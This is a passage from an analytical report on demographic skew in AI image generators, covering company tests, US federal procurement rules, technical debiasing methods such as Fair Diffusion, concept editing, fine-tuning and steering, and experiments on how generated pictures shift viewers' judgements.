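The system cards for the next generations contain no such figures. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, OpenAI tested prompts designed to produce forbidden content and found that 99.1 per cent led to a safe outcome in the standard mode. For Images 2.5, in September, OpenAI broke down a similar test by type of content and found that 0.36 per cent of the prompts in the "hate" category led to an unsafe picture that the filters missed. A model could pass both tests and still draw every engineer as a white man, because such a picture breaks no rule.

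Readers of the two cards therefore can't tell whether the share of women has risen or fallen from 21 per cent. The "thinking" mode in Images 2.0 adds another stage at which a language model can specify a person.

Personalised pictures can be skewed too. For *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, the data analyst Kieran Snyder collected pictures from people who had asked ChatGPT to use everything it knew about them to show them at work. Black women, nearly all in their thirties, appeared in 43 per cent of the pictures, although only about 5 per cent of the contributors were Black women in their thirties. Only about 15 pictures showed East or South Asian people, who made up about 20 per cent of the contributors. When ChatGPT drew a white man, it often described the choice as "neutral".

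Snyder started the collection by posting a picture in which ChatGPT had wrongly drawn her as Black. People with similar results may have been more likely to reply, so 43 per cent is probably not the rate among all users. But this doesn't easily explain why 39 per cent of the pictures showed nearly the same woman with a laptop. ChatGPT's explanations are weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason without any record of what caused the picture. Snyder suspects that OpenAI was trying to cover up a bias in the data, but the collection can't confirm that.

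The result is very different from that of OpenAI's own test of GPT-4o, which produced 79 per cent men. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, so a test with isolated prompts may be a poor guide to what a regular user gets.

### From Gemini to federal purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). One of its examples is a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. The order doesn't name any product, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the order's examples to Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

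The order attributes the pictures to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. Google said it had wanted to show a range of people but failed to make exceptions where a range was wrong. In both accounts the company's intervention caused the errors, but only the order faults the aim itself.

Federal agencies may now buy a language model only if it follows two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order objects to the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", among other practices. But its binding rules cover only models that generate "natural-language responses", so they largely exclude image generators, even though the order's first example came from image generation. The rules would arguably apply to a language model that rewrites image prompts, because it produces text.

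In December 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), telling agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a model or system card, and agencies may ask about system prompts and the results of bias tests. For image generators, agencies need to use this guidance only "where practicable". The memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

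By late 2026 agencies were applying the rules to individual contracts in different ways. The Pentagon issued templates on 20 October for purchases under the two principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). By contrast, the final clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factually, and must report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias. The government may run its own tests for bias. The clause took effect on 19 October and covers purchases of language models, chatbots and similar systems, according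 to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Historical accuracy makes it fairly clear who should appear in a picture of the Founding Fathers, but it doesn't settle who should appear in a picture of "a doctor", since there are doctors of every race and gender. Neither the order nor the budget office's memo specifies who a picture of a doctor should show.

### What an unspecified person should look like

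In 2022, OpenAI aimed to make its images of people reflect the world's population, so that a service with users in most countries didn't have to treat one country as the norm. But more than a third of the world's people live in India and China, so a worldwide mix would look odd in a leaflet for a Norwegian clinic. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI conceded that its choices might not match the makeup of any specific culture or region.

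Workforce shares, the benchmark used by Bloomberg and by Gupta and Brown, are closer to what people would see in real workplaces. Anyone can look them up for jobs with good statistics, but they don't exist for "a happy person" and they differ between countries. Small sets of pictures can also seem to exclude women even when the generator matches these shares. If pictures of engineers followed the US workforce, a set of four would show only men about half the time. Someone who thinks that barriers keep women out of engineering may also object to pictures that repeat the result.

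OpenAI has since said that when a prompt leaves people's appearance open, it eventually wants the images to reflect the user's locality. This would suit the Norwegian clinic if the person making the leaflet is in Norway, but it would work badly for a designer in Oslo with a client in Nairobi. Members of local minorities would also see mostly images of the majority, and users in different places would get different results from the same prompt, which would make the product harder to audit.

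Giving each listed group an equal share, as in the instruction that Leben extracted, requires no statistics and makes every listed group visible. But the shares depend on how the developer divides the list. With five ancestries, each gets 20 per cent of the pictures. If the developer splits one of them into two, the people it covered get a third, and people whose ancestry isn't listed get none.

The remaining position is that the company shouldn't intervene at all, because users know what their pictures are for and can name a gender or race when it matters, and a company that adds one for them may override their purpose. The complaints about storyboards and pizza support this view. But even without prompt rewriting, developers have already influenced the output by choosing and filtering the training data and setting the guidance scale. If the company leaves the output alone, users get the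 mix those decisions produced, which is mostly white people when the prompt doesn't name a race.

Much of this disagreement is about what a picture is for. Someone illustrating a labour market report has reason to want images that match the current workforce, while a publisher of children's books may want every reader to find someone who looks like them, so no single default suits both. A product could let users choose, or at least show them the rewritten prompt before generating the image. OpenAI's API already lets developers read the rewritten prompt afterwards.

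## Tests of ways to change who is depicted

Developers can change who appears in generated pictures without reweighting the training data or training a new model. They can add words to the prompt, steer the denoising, edit the weights that connect words to images, fine-tune the model, or adjust its internal signals while it runs. Researchers have tested all five approaches, usually aiming for equal shares of each group.

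### Adding words to the prompt

An instruction can be added to the prompt for any model, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested one on five models and five jobs. For a chief executive, the plain prompt was "A CEO in an office". The longer version added a request for a single person, no stereotypes and "diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". The researchers generated ten pictures for each combination of model, job and prompt, about 500 in all, and at least two people labelled each picture. The table shows the percentage of women without and with the instruction.

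| Job | DALL·E 3 | Imagen 4 | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL Turbo | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 70 → 100 | 50 → 90 | 56 → 33 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 100 |
| Software engineer | 60 → 100 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 43 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 |
| Athlete | 90 → 71 | 40 → 100 | 40 → 22 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 |
| Teacher | 70 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Nurse | 30 → 29 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

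Without the instruction, 15 of the 25 sets showed a single gender, eight of them only men and seven only women. With it, 13 sets still did, and all 13 showed only women. The average share of women rose from 52 to 75 per cent.

Race changed just as abruptly. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian. Imagen 4's chief executives went from all White to 89 per cent Asian and 11 per cent Black. FLUX.1-dev came closest to a mix, with its engineers split evenly among Asian, Black and White.

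The wording probably contributed to the overshoot. The researchers' example code requests one picture at a time, so the model can't balance each picture against the other nine. It can only make each one fit the word "diversity". If the most probable picture for that word shows a woman of colour, ten separate requests may produce ten women of colour. A program that picks "man" or "woman" at random for each request would avoid this.

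The percentages are imprecise. Some rest on fewer than ten pictures, since ten pictures can't give 29 per cent women. But if women and men were equally likely, ten pictures would all show women only about once in 1,000 tries, so chance can't explain the all-female sets. DALL·E 3's results are harder to interpret because OpenAI's service rewrites prompts. This might explain why 60 to 100 per cent of its figures looked Asian even with the plain prompts, whereas OpenAI's own test found 90 per cent White figures. Raza and colleagues didn't measure image quality or how well the pictures matched the prompts.

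An earlier experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 found a weaker effect. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) added to their prompts the phrase "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender", adapted to each job. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 67 to 56 percentage points, roughly from an 84–16 split to 78–22. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37.

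### What diversity instructions do to historical pictures

After Google's trouble with Gemini, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much diversity instructions reduced the factual accuracy of images. They used GPT-4o to list historical events and the groups of people who took part, and to label the participants' race or gender from Wikipedia passages. This gave 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

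The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of the participants' faces, with and without a diversity instruction, and labelled the faces with FairFace. Their accuracy score is the percentage of seven racial categories that are correctly present or absent in a picture. For example, if all the participants were White and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven categories are correct, so the score is 71 per cent. A second measure compares the number of racial groups in the picture with the number at the event. The table gives DALL·E 3's results, with the second measure converted into surplus groups per picture.

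| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Same, after step-by-step reasoning by a language model | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| Same, with facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| Same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The instruction lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on DALL·E 3 and 5.1 on Stable Diffusion 2. Averaged over two wordings, it made DALL·E 3's pictures more racially diverse in 54.7 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8 per cent of those cases.

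Even the plain prompt produced 1.3 groups too many. DALL·E 3's automatic rewriting may have diversified some pictures before the researchers added anything to the prompt. FairFace's mistakes can also raise the count, because a picture of ten White men gains a surplus group if the software labels one of them Latino.

Wan and colleagues summarise the effect as a 182 per cent rise in excess diversity. That figure averages four results for DALL·E 3. One of them matches a result for Stable Diffusion on every measure and is probably a copying error. The race results in the table don't depend on it.

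The last two rows of the table show the researchers' remedy, in which a language model establishes who was present before it writes the image prompt. Retrieval from Wikipedia worked best, and made the pictures more accurate than the plain prompt did. But the researchers found these passages with the same kind of search they had used to create the correct answers, which gives the method an advantage it wouldn't have with other sources. They also tested the method only on historical prompts, so the results don't show whether it keeps the variety in pictures of "a doctor". Stable Diffusion 2 couldn't produce meaningful images from the longer prompts.

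### Steering the denoising

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-step procedure that adds a term, γ, to the guided noise estimate and leaves the prompt unchanged.

1. The program looks for the job in a table of prompts that need correction.
2. It chooses a gender at random, with the probabilities the user has set.
3. During denoising, γ pushes the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the other way round.

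The random choice produces the intended shares of women and men only if the steering works. If each is chosen half the time, and steering towards women succeeds 80 per cent of the time while steering towards men always succeeds, women appear in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of the pictures.

The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with more than 150 jobs, generating 250 pictures per job and aiming for an even split between women and men. They grouped the jobs by whether most of the matching LAION pictures showed women or men. Steering moved the median share of women in both groups from clearly outside the range of 46 to 54 per cent to inside it. Some jobs still missed the range, including "dishwasher", because the model often drew the kitchen appliance.

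In the examples Friedrich and colleagues published, Fair Diffusion changes a firefighter's apparent gender while keeping the uniform and background almost the same. They give no overall score for quality or prompt match. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) reports that some settings of Fair Diffusion beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on both fairness and utility. The paper compares many settings of Fair Diffusion, with different guidance scales, against one reference point for the original model, so part of the improvement may come from a better choice of guidance scale.

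A user can also set a 70–30 split, for instance to match a country's workforce. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results. Steering towards "gay" or "homosexual" couples often produced two men, so correcting for sexual orientation skewed gender.

### Editing the cross-attention weights

Unified Concept Editing changes the model once, after which users can run it as usual. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the cross-attention matrices that turn each word's vector into a key and a value. For the vector c of a word such as "doctor", they set a new target output:

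v* = W_old(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

Here W_old is the original matrix, a₁ and a₂ are the vectors for attributes such as "male" and "female", and the α values set how much of each to add. The new matrix W minimises

Σ_edit ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_keep ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

The first sum moves the edited words towards their targets, and the second keeps other words where they were. A formula gives the best W directly, so this step takes less than a minute.

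The two aims can conflict. In a toy version with single numbers instead of vectors and matrices, W_old is 2, the edited word is 1 and the protected word is 2, so their outputs are 2 and 4. If the target for the edited word is 3, the best compromise is W = 2.2, which gives outputs of 2.2 and 4.4. The edited word moves only a fifth of the way to its target, and the protected word shifts too. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, so unrelated words interfere much less, but words for similar jobs can still affect each other.

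Gandikota and colleagues therefore work in rounds. The program generates test pictures for each job, estimates the gender split with CLIP and adjusts the α values. Once a job is within 5 percentage points of its target, the program moves it to the list of words to keep.

The paper tests the method on 35 jobs, with 250 pictures per job and a target of a 50–50 gender split. It reports each job's deviation from that target, which the table converts into the approximate share of the less common gender.

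| Job | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff | 0.5% | 45% |
| Librarian | 7% | 46.5% |
| Doctor | 11% | 40% |
| Analyst | 21% | 40% |
| Teacher | 29% | 47% |
| Average of 35 jobs | 16.5% | 39% |

CLIP both guided the edits and measured the result, so pictures in which CLIP wrongly detected the intended change would count as successes. For race, the researchers show only example pictures because they considered automatic labels too unreliable. The rest of the scene stays largely intact in these examples, but the paper's quality scores come from other uses of the method, such as removing artists' styles.

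### Fine-tuning towards a chosen mix

Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further, penalizing it when a batch of pictures didn't match a chosen distribution.

1. The model generates a batch of pictures for a job, and a classifier estimates each face's gender.
2. The program draws a random list of targets, each with a 50 per cent chance of "man" or "woman", and assigns them so that the faces have to change as little as possible.
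3. It works out how often each picture would receive each target over many such lists, and skips the pictures whose target is too uncertain.
4. It adjusts the parameters to move the remaining faces towards their targets. Other penalties keep the pictures close to the original model's and the faces realistic.

For example, the classifier might give the four pictures in a batch probabilities of 99, 95, 90 and 60 per cent of showing a man's face. The picture at 60 per cent gets the target "woman" if the list contains at least one "woman", which happens in 15 of 16 cases, or 94 per cent. The picture at 90 per cent gets that target only if the list contains at least two, which happens 69 per cent of the time. With the researchers' threshold of 80 per cent, the program pushes the picture at 60 per cent towards "woman" and doesn't push the picture at 90 per cent in either direction.

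Calculating exactly how each parameter affects the finished picture through all the denoising steps was too unstable for training. The researchers solved this by treating the input to each step as fixed. Training took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors.

They trained on 1,000 jobs and tested on 50 others, using separate classifiers for the test. Their bias score is the average difference in share between every pair of groups. The groups are two genders, four racial categories or the eight combinations of gender and race. The highest possible score falls as the number of groups grows, so the table includes it. All three corrections in the table targeted gender and race together.

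| Version | Gender | Race | Combined | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible bias | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Added phrase | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning reduced the average gender gap to 16 points, or a 58–42 split. Some of that gap is due to chance, because even a perfectly balanced model would show an average gap of about 6 points with 160 pictures per job.

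Training the text encoder reduced the gender score to 0.23, and training only five extra vectors placed before the prompt reduced it to 0.24. Training the text encoder and the denoiser together reduced it to 0.17, but training the denoiser sometimes spoiled skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and a human viewer saw as the other. A better score can therefore overstate the improvement viewers would notice, so the researchers recommend training the text encoder or the extra vectors.

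The target can be an unequal split. Shen and colleagues also aimed for 25 per cent of the people shown in each job to be aged about 40 or over, and reached an average of 24.8 per cent while keeping the improvements for gender and race.

### Adjusting internal features

Steering the model's internal signals takes no retraining. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) compares the cross-attention outputs for pairs of prompts with and without an attribute, such as "male", to get a steering vector for that attribute in each layer and at each denoising step. Before steering, the program checks whether the user's prompt already specifies a gender. It takes the dot product of the cross-attention output and each steering vector, and does not steer if the highest value across the image's regions exceeds a threshold. If prompts such as "a male doctor" average 10 on this measure and neutral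 ones average 4, the threshold is 7, halfway between them.

For a neutral prompt, the program picks a gender at random and changes each output h to

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h + α · v

The first term removes the part of h that lies along any of the gender directions, the columns of U. The second adds the vector v for the chosen gender, at the strength α typical of prompts that name that gender. Suppose h is (0.8, 5), where the first number encodes gender, positive for men, and the second encodes everything else. Removing the gender signal gives (0, 5), and adding a female signal of −1.2 gives (−1.2, 5). Without the removal step, the result would be (−0.4, 5), and the person's gender might look ambiguous.

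Gaintseva and colleagues tested the method for gender, race and age on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and SANA, a newer model with cross-attention. They report that it cut the average gap from equal shares by up to 87 per cent, which would shrink a gap of 40 percentage points to about 5. It had little effect, they report, on image quality or how well the images matched their prompts.

If the signal for a prompt such as "the Founding Fathers" fell below the threshold for race, the program would assign a race at random and repeat Gemini's mistake.

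Related methods intervene at other points. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) finds a gender direction in the text encoder and steers the prompt's vectors away from it. DiffLens, from *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), searches the image model for features associated with a bias. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) adjusts selected attention layers but makes one random choice for a whole batch, so a user who asks for four doctors could get four women, even if women and men appear equally often over many requests. EquiSteer chooses separately for each picture.

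### New jobs, several people and combined attributes

Unified Concept Editing did much worse in Shen and colleagues' test than in its developers' own. Shen and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 37 jobs, with gender as the only target, and the average gender gap on their 50 test jobs fell only from 67 to 59 points. The test included unusual jobs such as roustabout and geologist, so many were probably not among the 37 edited, and an edit to the word "doctor" doesn't necessarily affect "ophthalmic medical technician". The prompts were also worded differently.

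In their main test of fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues used only jobs that were new to the model, but they worded the prompts as in training. The correction was weaker on 40 varied prompts based on LAION captions, where the race score fell from 0.39 to 0.30, compared with 0.42 to 0.09 on the standard prompts. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", the gender gap fell only from 76 to 59 points. Plitsis and colleagues, searching for skewed prompts, likewise found that a model fine-tuned for balance passed on the standard list but failed on other wordings.

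Fine-tuning on prompts for one person also worked well for pictures of groups. The gender gap over all faces fell from 43 to 18 points in pictures of two people and from 42 to 16 in pictures of three. The race score fell from 0.45 to 0.15 for two people and from 0.44 to 0.19 for three.

Correcting the skew in one attribute can worsen the skew in another. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for race alone, the gender gap rose from 67 to 74 points. Tuning for gender and race together lowered the share of older people from 20.2 to 14.7 per cent, until they added age as a third target. Gandikota and colleagues found a possible reason in the original model, where men made up 48 per cent of the pictures for "a black person" but 96 per cent of those for "a native american person". Splitting pictures evenly between these two groups would produce 72 per cent men.

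Changing who appears for one prompt can also affect other prompts. *MIST* (2024) warns that editing a model to show more women as CEOs could make its teachers even more female, and proposes editing only the end-of-prompt marker, which summarises the whole prompt. After fine-tuning on jobs, Shen and colleagues noticed noisier cartoons and a poorer likeness of the rapper Snoop Dogg, though they based this on one researcher's view of a few pictures. A prompt for a painting of a woman still produced women, more of them Asian but no more of them Black or Indian. Fine-tuning on jobs, sports and personal descriptions together reduced the skews in all three, but seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

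Combining methods may help. *LightFair* (2025) adds a text-encoder correction to Unified Concept Editing. The main bias score fell from 0.78 to 0.31, and the score for how well images match the prompt rose from 28.9 to 30.6.

### Which results apply to newer models

The most detailed results for Fair Diffusion and for fine-tuning come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and those for Unified Concept Editing come from another early version of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that Unified Concept Editing works with any design that has linear cross-attention projections. But Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 process text and image tokens together, so developers can't reuse a method built for separate cross-attention layers without changing it.

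In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first looked for the layers in these models that matter most for the difference between two prompts. They ran the model on both prompts from the same random start, then replaced one layer's output in the first run with the same layer's output from the second. They judged a layer important if this changed the picture strongly towards the second one. Only a few layers had a large effect. The researchers then learned a steering direction for each attribute and applied it only in those layers, during part of the generation.

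Chen and colleagues report that FairFlow reduced skew for gender, race and their combinations in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, while preserving prompt match and image quality and adding almost no computing time. They also found that Fair Diffusion, when run on FLUX, produced pictures with less demographic variety than FairFlow's.

*HoloFair* (2026) compares Unified Concept Editing with a newer fine-tuning method, Fair-GRPO, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium. Fair-GRPO scored higher on all four fairness measures with both models. On 3.5 Medium, it also had a slightly better (lower) FID, 135.1 against 137.3. This shows that fine-tuning can reduce skews in a newer model too. However, Fair-GRPO differs from Shen and colleagues' method, so their results for new jobs and groups of people may not apply to Fair-GRPO.

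Raza and colleagues' experiment covers the widest range of recent systems but tests the least controllable correction. The more precise methods require access to a model's weights or internal signals, which users of closed products don't have.

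## Experiments on people who see the images

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that generated pictures can shift viewers' judgements within minutes. There is much less evidence that the shift lasts, and none of the studies below measured real hiring or career decisions.

### Choosing a financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 portraits of financial managers. Thirty observers classified the portraits by gender and race, and by majority vote 85 per cent showed White men. The researchers note that men of all races hold only 44.3 per cent of these jobs in the United States.

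They recruited 100 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiment had three stages.

1. Participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times with different photographs.
2. Half of them then looked at the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, in 100 rounds. The other half looked at fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns.
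3. Everyone repeated the first task.

The table shows how often each group chose the White man.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 points |

Viewing the images for two and a half minutes shifted about 7 choices in 100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 13. The share for Asian women fell the most, from 20.2 to 17.1 per cent. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task.

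These percentages don't show how many financial managers the participants believed were White men. Someone who thinks White men are the largest of the six groups should click on the White man every time, even if White men hold only 30 per cent of the jobs. The fractals show that repeating the task doesn't cause the shift, but they don't show what effect a balanced set of managers would have had.

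### Estimating percentages

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested balanced pictures too and asked for percentages directly. They ran four preregistered experiments on US participants from Prolific. Each participant described the person in each of six generated pictures, then answered a question. The "non-inclusive" pictures came from SDXL, and the "inclusive" ones from two versions of it that the researchers had fine-tuned for variety. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

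| Participants estimated the percentage of | Non-inclusive pictures | Inclusive pictures | Effect of non-inclusive pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | Not significant |
| US accountants, "math scientists" or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher estimates |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair | Higher estimates |
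| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with head coverings | Three with, three without | Higher estimates |

The inclusive pictures lowered the estimates in all four experiments. The main text gives no figures for the size of the shifts.

AlDahoul and colleagues call the lower estimates a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate can also be less accurate. One White chef among six is a share of 17 per cent, which is surely too low for the United States. The researchers would have had to compare people's estimates with workforce figures to find out whether the pictures made the estimates more accurate.

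Participants may also have guessed which answer was expected, because they had to state the race and gender of each person shown just before estimating how many people in the job were White or male. Someone scrolling past a picture in an article would rarely pay that much attention to race and gender.

The all-male sets were plausible, though. SDXL generated men about 90 per cent of the time for 16 of the professions that AlDahoul and colleagues audited, and at that rate a set of six pictures would show only men 53 per cent of the time.

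### Whether a label helps

AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that an AI system had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference. The researchers planned their samples to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed smaller ones.

The label did matter in another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, in which participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad and then saw an AI system's answer. When the answer differed from their own, participants who believed it came from an AI system changed their minds 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.8 per cent for those who believed it came from a person.

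People may weigh an AI system's answer to a question by how competent they think the system is, because the answer is a form of advice. Viewers may absorb a picture of six male accountants without asking who made it, because the picture isn't advice. If so, labelling generated pictures will do little to stop them from influencing people's impressions of a profession.

### No increase in a broader stereotype

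Another set of experiments on generated pictures found no harmful effect. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, analysed data from 1,881 US participants in three studies. Participants believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts from a list that included 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and saw four SDXL pictures for each prompt. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed a woman. A comparison group saw only pictures of objects, such as books and phones.

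Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. A positive score means they sorted faster when words for men, rather than words for women, shared a key with words such as "genius". The table shows the average scores.

| Pictures of each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
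| None, test only | | 0.18 | |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| At least three fit the stereotype | 0.15 | | |
| Two women, two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not raise the score. They also had no effect on how strongly participants said they associated brilliance with men.

Sim and colleagues emphasise that pictures contradicting the stereotype lowered the score, but this result was inconsistent across their three studies. Compared with the objects-only group, the score was clearly lower in Study 1, lower but not significantly so in Study 2, and slightly higher in Study 3. The average difference is −0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so the true effect may be close to zero.

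Sim and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the other experiments, because they measured a belief less directly related to what the pictures show. Someone who has just seen four male physicists may raise their estimate of how many physicists are men without changing their view of whether men are more brilliant. Stereotypical pictures also show viewers little they didn't already expect. The evidence so far suggests that generated pictures can influence judgements about the job or group they show, but not that they strengthen more general beliefs about men and women.

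In Study 3, the researchers also asked participants which mix of people an image generator should show. Forty-four per cent preferred the real mix in each occupation, 32 per cent preferred equal numbers and 4 per cent wanted pictures that contradict the stereotype. Women who had just seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures chose equal numbers more often than women who had seen only objects, while men's preferences hardly changed.

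### Comparison with image searches

People had been seeing skewed pictures of occupations online long before image generators existed. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, tested the effect of such pictures on 423 people from a nationally representative US sample. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each, another searched Google News for them and uploaded a written description of each, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

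On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group, a difference of 3 per cent of the scale's length. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. Reading descriptions had no measurable effect compared with the control group.

Guilbeault and colleagues point out that a sentence about a doctor can leave out the doctor's gender, but a picture usually can't. This also applies to generated pictures.

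The size of the effect may differ for generated images. Participants in the Google experiment searched for a picture, chose it and uploaded it, which takes more thought than glancing at an illustration. They may also have treated photographs from real websites as evidence of who does a job. But image generators often produce more skewed results than a search engine does. Zhou and colleagues' audit, for example, found larger skews in three generators than in Google's image results.

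In a later experiment, reported in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) asked 459 people to estimate the average age of workers in each occupation. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so much of this gap may come from what they already believed. Someone who already thinks of an occupation as young and female may pick a picture to match.

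People in the control group saw no pictures of occupations, but those who thought of an occupation as female still estimated its workers to be 2.15 years younger. In the same analysis, the gap was only 0.84 years larger among people who had uploaded pictures, so 0.84 years is a better guide to what the pictures added than 5.46 years.

### Whether the shift lasts

Most of these experiments measured the effect immediately. Glickman and Sharot write that how long it lasts still needs testing.

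The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from the 2024 Google experiment. Its participants also took an implicit association test for linking men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat their implicit results as suggestive, because the scores varied more between their studies than people's stated ratings did. The experiment used search results rather than generated images, and three days is a short time for testing whether a change in attitude lasts.

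Sim and colleagues found that the more often people use image generators, the more strongly they tend to endorse gender stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.19 in Study 2. They suggest that long-term exposure could explain this. But people who hold such views may also be more likely to use image generators, or some other trait may explain both.

A shift that fades within hours could still matter if people see such pictures every day. Glickman and Sharot found that a biased AI system influenced people more with repetition, though their task did not involve pictures of people. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, and a program then showed them an answer that was on average 25 points too high. Over five rounds, their own estimates became about 1 point more biased per round. No comparable experiment has yet exposed people to generated portraits repeatedly over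 weeks.

### Hiring and the choice of pictures

The closest evidence on hiring comes from Vlasceanu and Amodio's *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022). They showed 130 US participants image-search results for four jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Men appeared in 90 per cent of the pictures for some jobs and in half for others. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant for each job.

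Participants chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing the balanced pictures. Before the experiment, they had tended to assume that people in all four jobs were men. After it, they named a woman as the more likely jobholder in 58 per cent of answers in the balanced condition, compared with 31 per cent in the male-dominated one. Two further studies compared mostly male pictures with mostly female ones. In both, the pictures affected whom participants expected to be hired, and in the second they also affected whom participants chose to hire.

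This effect is large, but the experiment was designed to reveal one. Participants knew almost nothing about the jobs except what the pictures showed, and their hiring choices had no consequences. The pictures would probably matter much less to a manager hiring an accountant, who has met accountants, reads applications and has to work with the person chosen.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan state in their abstract that searching for images amplifies bias in hiring preferences. Their main evidence is that participants in the control group, who had seen no pictures of occupations, recommended hiring younger people for occupations associated with women. This correlation can't show that pictures changed anyone's preferences.

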